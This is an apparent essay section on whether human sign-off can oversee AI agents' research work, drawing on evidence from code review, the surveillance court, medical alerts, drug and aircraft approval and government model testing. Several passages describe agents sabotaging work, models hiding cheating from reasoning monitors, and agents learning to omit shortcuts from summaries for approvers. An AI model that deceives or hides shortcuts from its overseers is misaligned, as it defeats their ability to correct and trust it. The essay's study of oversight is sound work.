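Applied to AI research, these figures suggest that as agents improve, reviewers would catch a smaller share of bad requests, but fewer bad requests would get through. Suppose a lab reviews 10,000 requests, and its reviewers miss faults at the rates that Wolfe and colleagues found. If 10% of requests are bad, the reviewers miss 160 of 1,000. If agents improve until only 1% are bad, the reviewers miss 30 of 100. The number of bad requests falls tenfold, but the number that get through falls only about fivefold, because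 reviewers catch 70% of them instead of 84%.

The result is worse for catching sabotage. Better agents make fewer accidental mistakes, but greater skill doesn't make a model with hidden goals any less likely to plant a fault. If honest errors disappear while the number of sabotaged requests stays the same, the reviewer expects less trouble and misses more of the sabotage.

Looking for a tool in a picture takes seconds, while an approver may have days to read a training plan, so the size of the effect could be different in an AI lab, where nobody appears to have tested it. The two sets of results on agent commands are consistent with the pattern. In Wauters's game, about a third of the commands were threats, and players missed a third of those threats. Anthropic's testers each saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones, and 86% missed it. But the players knew they were looking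 for threats and the testers did not, which could explain much of the gap.

### The surveillance court

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is well known for its high approval rate. It decides whether the government may spy on suspected foreign agents inside the United States, and it normally hears only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 it received nearly 34,000 applications and denied 11. Critics called it a rubber stamp, especially after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks revealed how much surveillance it had allowed.

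The court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, answered in letters to the Senate that year. The government usually submits a draft at least a week before it wants a decision. The court's lawyers read the draft and raise problems, and the government can then revise the application or drop it. The published figures counted only final applications, so they left out most of the effect of the review. When the court began keeping its own count, it found that its questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted between July and September 2013.

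Such a figure is hard to reconcile with judges who sign without reading. An engineer at an AI lab could have an equally high approval rate and still screen requests heavily, if she sent weak ones back and approved them once the agents had fixed them.

Critics answer that changes do not show whether the court catches what matters. James Robertson, a former judge of the court, argued in 2013 that judges need to hear both sides of a case, and nobody in that courtroom speaks for the person under surveillance. The court also decided for itself which changes counted as substantive. Walton, too, acknowledged that the court had to rely on the accuracy of what the government told it and could not investigate whether the government was breaking the court's rules.

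A later case supports the critics. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions across four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The court had approved all four. One unusually controversial case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows how a conscientious reviewer can fail. The judges could question what was in the applications but could not see what the FBI had left out. The inspector general found the omissions because his staff could read the FBI's files.

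An approver who relies on an agent's summary is in the same position as the judges. She might send back a quarter of the requests for better explanations and still approve a training run when the agent has left out its worst test result.

### How a lab could detect rubber-stamping

A lab that wants to know whether its reviewers are rubber-stamping needs four measurements, because each of them can mislead when used alone.

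An audit of human sign-off should first count refusals. A reviewer who has approved 2,000 requests in a row deserves a closer look, and Yu and colleagues suggest that teams automatically flag long runs of approvals for a second inspection. But a long run may only mean that the requests were good, and a reviewer who knows that refusals are counted can refuse a few harmless requests to avoid being flagged.

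The lab should also record what changed between the first version of each request and the approved one, as Walton's court did. Someone other than the reviewer needs to judge whether the changes mattered, since correcting a typo and removing leaked test questions would otherwise count the same.

Review time is informative only if the lab measures how long reviewers spend reading, not how long requests wait. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time between when a pull request was opened and when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while reviewers wrote fewer comments. Yu and colleagues think the requests were probably waiting longer in a queue and getting less attention once a reviewer looked at them. A record of how long the reviewer had each file open would be better, though it would not show whether she was reading it.

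Tests with planted faults come closest to measuring how well reviewers catch problems. Anthropic's 97% approval rate could mean either that users were careless or that the commands were safe. In its test with planted dangerous commands, people, or at least its paid testers, missed most of them.

The results depend heavily on which faults the lab plants. Reviewers who catch every command that would wipe a disk may still miss a harmful script with a familiar name, as the players of Wauters's game did. The lab also needs to plant enough faults for a reliable figure. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. And if planted faults are much more common than real ones, the test will overstate how well reviewers do on an ordinary day, because people find common targets more easily. The extra alertness could still be useful, since Wolfe and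 colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of searching with many targets, and feedback on each answer, helped people find rare targets afterwards.

The measurements can help separate the three causes of a rising approval rate. If the agents' work has improved, reviewers refuse fewer requests but spend about as long reading as before and catch about as many planted faults, though they may miss some because faults have become rarer. If reviewers are paying less attention, their reading time and catch rate fall together, most sharply late in the day or after many requests. A reviewer who has come to trust the agents too much may keep reading and even comment on a planted fault, then approve the request anyway.

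## What happens to review when there is more to review?

A reviewer who catches most planted faults in a quiet month may catch far fewer when she has five times as much to read. If agents produce more work than people can review, reviewers take longer to respond or read less carefully, and some work is accepted without human review where the rules allow it. The labs keep their review records private, so the closest evidence comes from open-source AI projects, where anyone can see who reviewed a change and what they wrote.

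### Open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues analysed pull requests in 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they found no trace of coding agents, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Developers merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests in each quarter of the study.

The study tracked 337 contributors who submitted work in all four quarters. Their median output rose 183%, from about 6,300 lines of code in early 2024 to 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026. For contributors who showed signs of using AI, the increase was 202%.

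Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at changes that carried a trace of AI use, such as a coding tool's signature, and at changes from 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. That volume suggests heavy use of automation.

| Type of change | Human review rate, early 2024 | Human review rate, June 2026 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
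|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Detected AI use | None found | 71% | None found | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Throughout the study, people reviewed roughly 80% of the changes with no detected AI use. The share of all changes that developers merged without human review rose from 24% to 32%. Nearly all of this rise came from the high-volume accounts, whose share of merged changes grew from 5% to 15%.

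The share of high-volume accounts' changes that people reviewed fell mainly because newer projects entered the data. In the 332 repositories active in every quarter, people reviewed 44% of these changes in June 2026, compared with 49% in early 2024, although the rate had dipped to 29% in February. Established projects seem to have mostly kept their review habits, while newer ones accepted most of these changes without human review.

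Reviewers also wrote far fewer comments per line. By June 2026, changes without detected AI use received comments at 46% of the early-2024 rate, and changes with detected AI use at 36% of that rate. This was largely because pull requests had become bigger. The monthly figures imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while those with detected AI use averaged 770. Comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.1.

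Comments measure reviewers' attention only indirectly. A reviewer can read a change closely and find nothing to say, and an automated reviewer may already have pointed out the small mistakes that people used to mention. The line counts also include software-generated files, which nobody would normally read.

AI use is also hard to detect, because some coding tools leave no trace and a common way of merging changes erases the traces that others leave. Bodkin and colleagues detected AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study and treat this as a minimum. Many changes in the "no detected AI use" group probably contained AI-written code, which might explain why comments fell in both groups.

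The difference in review rates between the two groups, typically about eight percentage points, disappears when projects are weighted by their number of core contributors instead of their number of pull requests. With that weighting, people reviewed 78% of both kinds of change in June 2026. A few busy projects that merge many AI-written changes unread probably explain the gap.

Open-source maintainers have different incentives from a lab's employees. Even so, review comments per line fell by more than half between 2024 and 2026, and a regulator who checked only how often ordinary changes were reviewed would have noticed no decline.

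### A company that doubled its output

Similar changes happened at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer decided in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows 802 of its developers through 196,212 pull requests. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then, total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

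The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented less often, on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. They approved about half without comment in both periods.

However, the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, as she had before the change, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of close attention to give, and the extra pull requests got silent approval or no human review. By my simplest calculation, the share that nobody reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the number of pull requests tripled, so about nine times as many went unreviewed.

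A law requiring human approval of every change would have ruled out the second of these routes, so reviewers would have had to approve nearly 50% more pull requests. If they could not do any more close review, the law would have led to more silent approvals or a longer queue.

Review did slow the work somewhat. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging and drew about 9% more human comments. Reviewers were evidently not approving AI-written code more readily than other code. Chen and Stratton likewise found that reviews took longer after firms adopted agents. The company still doubled its output despite the delays, partly because it began to allow some changes with only an AI system's approval.

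The reduction in human review did no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, which suggests that the automated reviewers made up for the lost human attention, or that it had not been catching much. Restoring it by law might have slowed work and prevented few ordinary bugs. But this measure, like the same company's bug-fix records, leaves out any fault that nobody noticed.

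### Agents' pull requests elsewhere

Human review is much rarer in a broader sample of agents' work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61%. Another 23% were reviewed only by other agents, and people visibly took part in 16%. More than a quarter of the human comments steered the agent instead of assessing its code. Bodkin and colleagues' figure of about 70% covers merged changes at prominent AI projects, so review habits evidently vary a great deal between projects.

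When people do review AI-written code, they may need more rounds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The software company's records showed no such difference. The paper also describes Haider and Zimmermann's study of comments on 3,177 agent-written pull requests, in which reviewers often raised documentation, style, testing and security as well as whether the code worked.

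Some open-source projects have responded to the extra load by adopting policies on AI use. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), these policies generally allow AI assistance but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. Projects that adopted them had more disclosure and more extensive discussion during review. This is encouraging for supporters of sign-off, although projects that already took review seriously may have been the most likely to adopt a policy.

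None of these studies measures the screening effect directly. Chan and colleagues note that little data exists on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI.

### How fast people can review code

The best-known benchmark for review speed is older than AI coding agents. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two data sets, covering 371 and 246 programs. The programmers followed the Personal Software Process, reviewing their own designs and code and recording the defects they found. At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or slower, code reviews found more than half of the defects. Speed made a significant difference even after Kemerer and Paulk controlled for the programmers' ability.

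The median AI-written change at the software company was 66 lines long, which would take 20 minutes to review at 200 lines an hour. At the same rate, the average AI-assisted change in Bodkin and colleagues' data would take nearly four hours. Some of those lines need no reading, but an approver who signs off on such a change in five minutes has probably not examined most of it.

At the same speed, a colleague required to review what the median regular contributor submitted would have needed about 31 hours a quarter in early 2024 and 89 hours, or more than two working weeks, by mid-2026. An organisation could find that time if it cared enough. But suppose Anthropic's engineers started from the same level in 2024 and then produced 45 times as much. Reviewing one engineer's code would take about 1,400 hours a quarter, nearly three people's full-time work.

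The benchmark may not apply exactly, because the programmers Kemerer and Paulk studied were checking their own work, and somebody else's code usually takes longer to understand. On the other hand, a reviewer today can ask an AI system to explain an unfamiliar function. If a code review at the recommended speed finds a little over half of the defects, a rule enforcing that speed would cause a long delay and still let many defects through.

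Requiring a review does not ensure that people do it slowly enough. In *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, Paulk (2005) observed that teams can hold every required review and still review faster than recommended. Their records would look complete, as would an AI lab's if its approvers signed everything on time.

### Doctors and electronic alerts

Evidence from medicine can help separate the effect of workload from the gradual loss of attention that Yu and colleagues suspected among code reviewers. Electronic health record systems alert doctors to drug interactions and remind them about care such as vaccinations, and they can accept or override each alert or reminder. Doctors override between 49% and 96% of alerts, and people often blame "alert fatigue". The term covers both having too many alerts to deal with at once and no longer noticing an alert after seeing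 it for months.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations with records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. Between 2010 and mid-2013, these clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts.

With each additional reminder per visit, a clinician became 30% less likely to accept any given one. On that estimate, going from two reminders per visit to four would halve the acceptance rate, so the clinician would accept about the same number of reminders as before.

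Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

Clinicians with a heavier overall workload, measured by patients seen in a year, were no less likely to accept reminders. Ancker and colleagues also followed 46 clinicians' responses to six newly introduced reminders and found no decline in acceptance over time. However, they cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so whether responses decline may depend on the kind of alert.

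If approvers in an AI lab behave like these clinicians, a busy day harms review less than a request with fifteen warnings, most of which the approver has seen before. The lab could then improve review by removing duplicate warnings, without hiring anyone. But Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians rather than varying the number of alerts each received. Those who received more reminders may have received more irrelevant ones, and ignoring those is good judgement. The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, which could reflect carelessness or a badly designed system.

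### Claims rejected in 1.2 seconds

In many American states, a health insurer must have a doctor review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled this requirement. Its software compared each treatment with the patient's diagnosis and picked out mismatches. According to former employees, company doctors then signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, including 121,000 by one doctor, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

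At that speed, the 300,000 rejections took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At ten minutes each, they would have taken 50,000 hours. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said reviewing every rejection by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors.

Cigna replied that the story was "riddled with factual errors". It said the software only matches codes, involves no AI, and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. According to Cigna, the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and 94% of the claims checked are paid automatically. A doctor whose claim fails can resubmit it with a corrected code or appeal. Cigna also said its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, which contradicts the former employees, but it did not say how long they spend on them.

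The courts have not settled the matter. A judge let part of a lawsuit over the system proceed in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they filed a joint stipulation in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026) asking for more time.

If matching codes is enough to decide a claim correctly, quick signatures do little harm because a doctor's review adds little. But codes can leave out relevant facts. ProPublica reported that Cigna rejected a patient's claim for a vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed that he was deficient. An independent reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. One case is weak evidence of the overall error rate, and appeals would not reveal it either, since Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to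 appeal.

An AI lab gains time when its approvers say yes, so it benefits from fast signatures just as Cigna did when its doctors' denials saved it money. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with state law, but it was responding to a reporter's description of a system Cigna had already used for more than a decade. A regulator of AI research that saw only the signatures could be just as slow to discover rubber-stamping.

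### Summaries in place of the work

An approver who has too much to read can ask for a summary. This is more responsible than signing in batches, because she can give two pages her full attention, and it may be the only practical way to review a month of work by thousands of agents. Researchers at OpenAI already seem to be doing something similar. Roon, the pseudonymous employee whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote that staff had no real choice but to have one copy of a model read another's output.

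The screening effect then depends on what the summary includes, because an approver cannot question a problem the summary leaves out, as the surveillance court's judges discovered.

AI companies have found such omissions in their own models. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide its intention and kept cheating. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on sets of tasks that each had a built-in way to cheat. In most of these sets, the models very rarely mentioned the cheat in their written reasoning. Training that rewarded correct answers initially made models more open about what had influenced those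 answers, but the improvement levelled off.

The two findings show that a lab cannot rely on a model to mention the shortcuts it takes. Both concern models' written reasoning, however, so neither measures how often a summary written for an approver would mislead her.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests involve a shortcut that an approver would refuse if she knew about it. If she reads only the agents' summaries, and they mention 90% of these shortcuts, she can refuse at most 45 of the 50. If the summaries mention only 70%, she can refuse at most 35. Assuming she refuses every shortcut she reads about and approves everything else, her approval rate rises from 95.5% to 96.5%, which makes the work look better even though it contains just as many shortcuts.

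An approver's refusals could even teach agents to hide shortcuts. If a lab trains its agents on approvers' decisions, an agent that admits a shortcut gets a refusal, while one that keeps quiet about it gets an approval. Training would then reward agents for keeping quiet, much as the penalty did in Baker and colleagues' experiment. A lab could avoid this by keeping sign-off decisions out of its training data, but those decisions are also an easily collected record of what its staff want.

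Agents' descriptions may also influence reviewers in subtler ways. Both *Plausible Is Not Enough* and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cite research that links agents' descriptions of their pull requests to how much people engage with the requests and whether they merge them. Agents that write clear descriptions may also write better code, so this link does not prove that a good description can get bad code merged.

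People's own summaries can be wrong too. Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example, in which a team builds a tool that runs experiments and automatically promotes the best model. Colleagues have reviewed every pull request, and the team leader explains the design well. But he believes the tool leaves unfinished runs out of the ranking, when it actually fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody notices the mistake until an auditor asks to see the code that is supposed to exclude unfinished runs.

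## Have compulsory approvals slowed work in other fields?

No AI lab has yet worked under a compulsory sign-off rule, but software teams, drug companies and aircraft makers have needed approvals for decades. Their experience gives some idea of how long approvals take, which problems they catch, and what organisations do to avoid waiting.

### Software change boards

Many large companies require a software team to get approval from a change advisory board before changing a live system. The board, a committee from outside the team, often meets every week or two and is meant to stop changes that would cause an outage.

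The best-known evidence on these boards comes from DORA, a research programme on software delivery that now belongs to Google Cloud. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people about how often their organisations released software, how long finished code took to reach users, what share of changes caused failures, and how long recovery took. It then sorted the answers into four groups. In the typical low-performing organisation, code took one to six months to reach users, and about half of changes caused failures. In the typical elite organisation, code took less than a day, and at most 15% of changes caused failures.

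In DORA's survey, respondents whose organisations required an outside board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate. Teams with more approvals also tended to release larger batches of changes less often, and more changes failed.

A team that waits two weeks for the board's approval saves up two weeks of changes and releases them together. If something then breaks, the engineers have to search through 50 changes instead of one. The wait could therefore cause some of the failures that the board is there to prevent.

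The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because only about 12% of respondents, roughly 120 people, were low performers. The performance measure also includes the time code takes to reach users, including any wait for approval. Slow approval by itself therefore pushes an organisation towards the bottom group.

The finding on failure rates avoids that problem, but DORA observes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals. Boards would then be most common where the software was already fragile. Even if a board prevented many failures, its company could still have as many as a company that never needed a board. A survey taken at a single moment cannot show how boards affect failures if failures also lead companies to set up boards. DORA also recruited people through mailing lists, social media and respondents' own contacts. Most were probably familiar with DevOps,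 a way of working that favours small, frequent releases, and may already have disliked approval boards.

Newer results mostly agree with DORA's, though they have similar weaknesses. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that sending every change to a board was not linked to better availability or fewer failed changes, although effective change management overall was linked to much better availability. Fleming, in *How regulated organizations accelerate through smart approvals*, reports that financial firms requiring one manual approval had a median delivery score three times that of firms requiring six. Firms that used committees drawn from several departments did worst, which Fleming attributes to the difficulty of scheduling meetings. Fleming works for Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing code, and the scores measure delivery rather than failures. DORA (2025) has since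 found that AI use is linked to faster delivery but often to less stable software, though it did not retest approval boards.

Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, had better data because it examined firms' own records of more than a million changes made in 2019. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some had never rejected one, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Major changes were still twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. They are also more complex, so neither figure proves that the boards caught nothing. But the regulator suspected that many boards acted more as "flight control" than as a check on quality, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*. Such a board is useful because it stops two teams from changing the same system on the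 same night, but it can do this without anyone reading the code.

Firms with long-established arrangements for governing changes had higher success rates, so some forms of approval may help. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change while the team is writing it, with automatic tests to catch faults early. It also warns against putting every change through the same process, because reviewers then have less time for the risky ones. A sign-off rule for AI research could avoid much of the delay that boards cause by accepting a colleague's review. However, all these failure rates concern ordinary faults, and none of the studies tested whether colleagues or boards would catch sabotage.

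Teams can get round a slow board by saving up changes or by using the emergency route. The FCA's review noted that emergency changes can go ahead without the usual checks. An AI lab under pressure could likewise put a month of code into one request, or classify many experiments as urgent.

### Drug approval in the United States

Drug approval has a stronger record of catching bad products, sometimes because it delayed them. In September 1960 a company applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Under the law of the time, the company could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. The FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept finding the safety evidence inadequate, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application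 the next year. Kelsey had first worried about nerve damage and did not foresee the birth defects, but her refusals kept the drug off the American market until others discovered them. In 1962 Congress ended automatic permission, and companies have since had to wait for the FDA's approval.

A pause in AI research would help in this way only if evidence about the risk arrived during the pause. The evidence about thalidomide came from countries that had already approved the drug.

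By the early 1990s, drug companies commonly waited about two years for the FDA to decide on an application. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge them for reviews, and in return it promised decisions by set dates. *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the fees sped up approvals by paying for more reviewers. The average review time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approving, Recalling Drugs at a Faster Pace* (2002). For priority drugs, which promise a significant advance on existing treatments, it fell from 20 months to six. Approval times had been falling slowly before the law and fell much faster after it.

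So much of the earlier delay was probably time in a queue, which more reviewers shortened, as the queue formula predicts. A *Health Affairs* study, mentioned in HBW Insight's *Rx Withdrawals*, found that approval times depended on how much money the FDA had, not on where it came from. But the deadlines came at the same time as the money, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

#### Approvals just before a deadline

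The deadlines may have made some decisions worse. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and two colleagues published a study of drugs the FDA had approved since 1993, comparing those approved in the two months before a deadline with the rest. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or needed a "black box" warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives the original results. The FDA then pointed out errors, and KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected results from July.

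| Version | Drugs approved near a deadline | Share with severe problems | Other drugs | Share with severe problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 97 | 14% | 216 | 3% |
| July 2008 | 88 | 15% | 226 | 5% |

Carpenter admitted to leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed "a whole bunch". After the corrections, drugs approved near a deadline were three times as likely to have severe problems, down from more than four times. The numbers are small, since 15% of 88 is about 13 drugs. If five of those were counted by mistake, the rate would fall to 9%.

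Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, followed the drugs for longer and found the same pattern. The FDA made many of its decisions just before deadlines, and drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the harm arose late in the process, when reviewers should have been discussing the drug's risks and deciding what to tell doctors on its label.

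Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the analysis still contained errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After cleaning the data and adding variables, they found a link that was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist, and the agency had an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable. The deadline may have caused none of the difference, because a drug with worrying side effects may take longer to review, and so end up near the deadline, and also be more likely to need a warning later.

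Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly answer that objection by studying informal deadlines such as the end of the year. About 20% of drug approvals came in surges before the December holidays, compared with the 8% or so expected in the whole month if approvals were evenly spread. Those drugs were associated with more harm to patients after approval. A drug does not become riskier because its review ends in December, so a more likely explanation is that regulators hurried to finish pending reviews, although companies might also time their applications around the calendar.

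The fees do not seem to have made approvals generally worse. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2006) found no significant difference in the rate of black box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law, though some of its authors worked for the FDA. The GAO found that a larger share of recent drugs had left the market, but BioCentury's *GAO reports on PDUFA* (2002) reports that the size of the increase depended on the period chosen, and the FDA said there were too few withdrawals to draw conclusions.

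I think paying for more reviewers shortened the wait with little loss of safety, but the deadlines probably led to some poor decisions in the last few weeks before them. A law that gave AI approvers three days to decide would create the same problem on the third day. An approver who hadn't finished reading would have to either refuse a request she had found no fault with or sign it without reading the rest.

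Drug companies adapted by paying for faster reviews. In 2008 their fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA planned to spend on reviewing new drugs. No law required the agency to meet its deadlines, but Congress looked at its record when deciding whether to renew the fees, so a slow FDA risked losing that money. An AI lab whose chips stood idle during each approval would have just as strong a reason to pay for more reviewers and to complain about slow ones.

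### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new airliner design before airlines can use it, but for decades Congress has let the agency appoint manufacturers' employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. The practice began because the FAA could not do all the work itself. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

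The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at Boeing, who dealt directly with the agency's specialists. In 2009 Boeing moved to an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization, under which the company chose and managed the engineers and the FAA supervised them as a unit.

For each part of an aircraft, the manufacturer writes a certification plan for proving that the part meets the safety rules. The FAA decides which plans to keep and which to delegate to the manufacturer. Company engineers then do the tests and calculations, and another company engineer, acting for the FAA, signs to confirm that the results comply. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 plans for the 737 MAX, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

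The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, about five years after Boeing applied. Design and flight testing took much of that time. Boeing's own staff gave most of the approvals, so the company seldom had to wait for a government engineer to be free. Avoiding those waits mattered a great deal to Boeing, which was trying to catch up with a new Airbus model.

Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down when the nose appeared too high. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful at low speeds in 2016, late in the certification process. According to the inspector general, the company did not send the FAA any certification documents detailing the change. The agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots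 needed said they did not, so their approvals covered a weaker system than the one airlines received.

The same thing could easily happen in AI research. An approver might sign off on a training plan on Monday, and agents might change the practice problems on Wednesday because an early test went badly. Unless the lab requires new approval for such a change, the approval on file will not match the actual run.

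The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the engineers who acted for the FAA inside Boeing knew about this, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the engineers in this role who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

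These inquiries do not prove that delegation always fails. An advisory committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound, and American flying had become much safer during the decades when manufacturers' employees gave approvals. The House committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, so approvals by government staff would not have been free of pressure either. But on the MAX, the formal requirement stayed in place and every plan was signed, while Boeing took over most of the work of meeting that requirement.

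Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each engineer a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf, and company managers who interfere with those engineers face civil penalties. Manufacturers have to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design feature.

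The law made the engineers more independent, but not fully. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the act reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that made retaliation harder, but that retaliation was still possible through decisions about pay and layoffs. Approvals also seem to have slowed. Boeing had planned to deliver two more versions of the aircraft, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, around the start of the decade, but neither was certified by the beginning of 2025. Part of that delay came from a fault in the engines' anti-icing system, which was a good reason to withhold approval.

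A lab employee who signs off on AI research would be in much the same position as Boeing's engineers, since the company would choose her, pay her and decide whether to promote her. She would have less protection than they do now unless the law also dealt with her manager.

### Government review before release

AI's nearest equivalent to these approvals is government testing of a model before release. An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary testing window that can delay a release by up to 30 days. The wait does not delay research if the company can keep using the model in-house in the meantime, as it can when waiting for a licence to release.

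OpenAI proposed a compulsory version in the same week. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest. The institute's warning about CAISI's capacity applies to this proposal, not to the executive order. American drug law had the same default until 1962, but Kelsey could restart her clock by asking for more evidence, and OpenAI's blueprint describes no such option for CAISI.

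CAISI's workload could grow quickly. If five companies each released six models a year that needed testing, and each review took 30 days, CAISI would have two or three models under review at any time. If releases became twice as frequent, it would have about five, and the same staff would have to do half as much work on each model or let some through untested. The institute estimates that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, less than a sixth of what the FDA had for drug reviews in 2008. It expects experts to be scarcer than computing power, because the labs can pay them far more than the agency can.

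It suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it misses a deadline, instead of letting the model through. A staff shortage would then cause delays, as it did at the FDA before 1992. This would give companies a reason to support a larger budget for CAISI, while under OpenAI's version they would gain from a small one.

OpenAI's blueprint also relies on private auditors, whom the labs would hire and pay. The institute objects that the auditors would depend on the companies they check, and that with only about five leading developers, the government could do the work itself. The FAA delegated approvals to Boeing's staff because it had far too many to handle. A government that reviewed a few models a year would not have that reason to delegate, but one that tried to approve every change to a lab's code would soon need the lab's own staff to help.

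Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a testing system modelled on the FAA, in which the government could block or reverse a release. The FAA has detailed rules for what makes an aircraft safe, but the institute notes that nobody has yet agreed how to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement. An evaluator with the power to refuse a model would still need to know which results should lead to refusal.

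### Where the comparisons fail

A drug company applies for approval to sell a specific drug after its trials are over. A research agent's plans may change within days, because what it tries next depends on earlier results. An approver can either pause the work to review each change, which is slow, or approve a general plan without reviewing much of what the agent later does.

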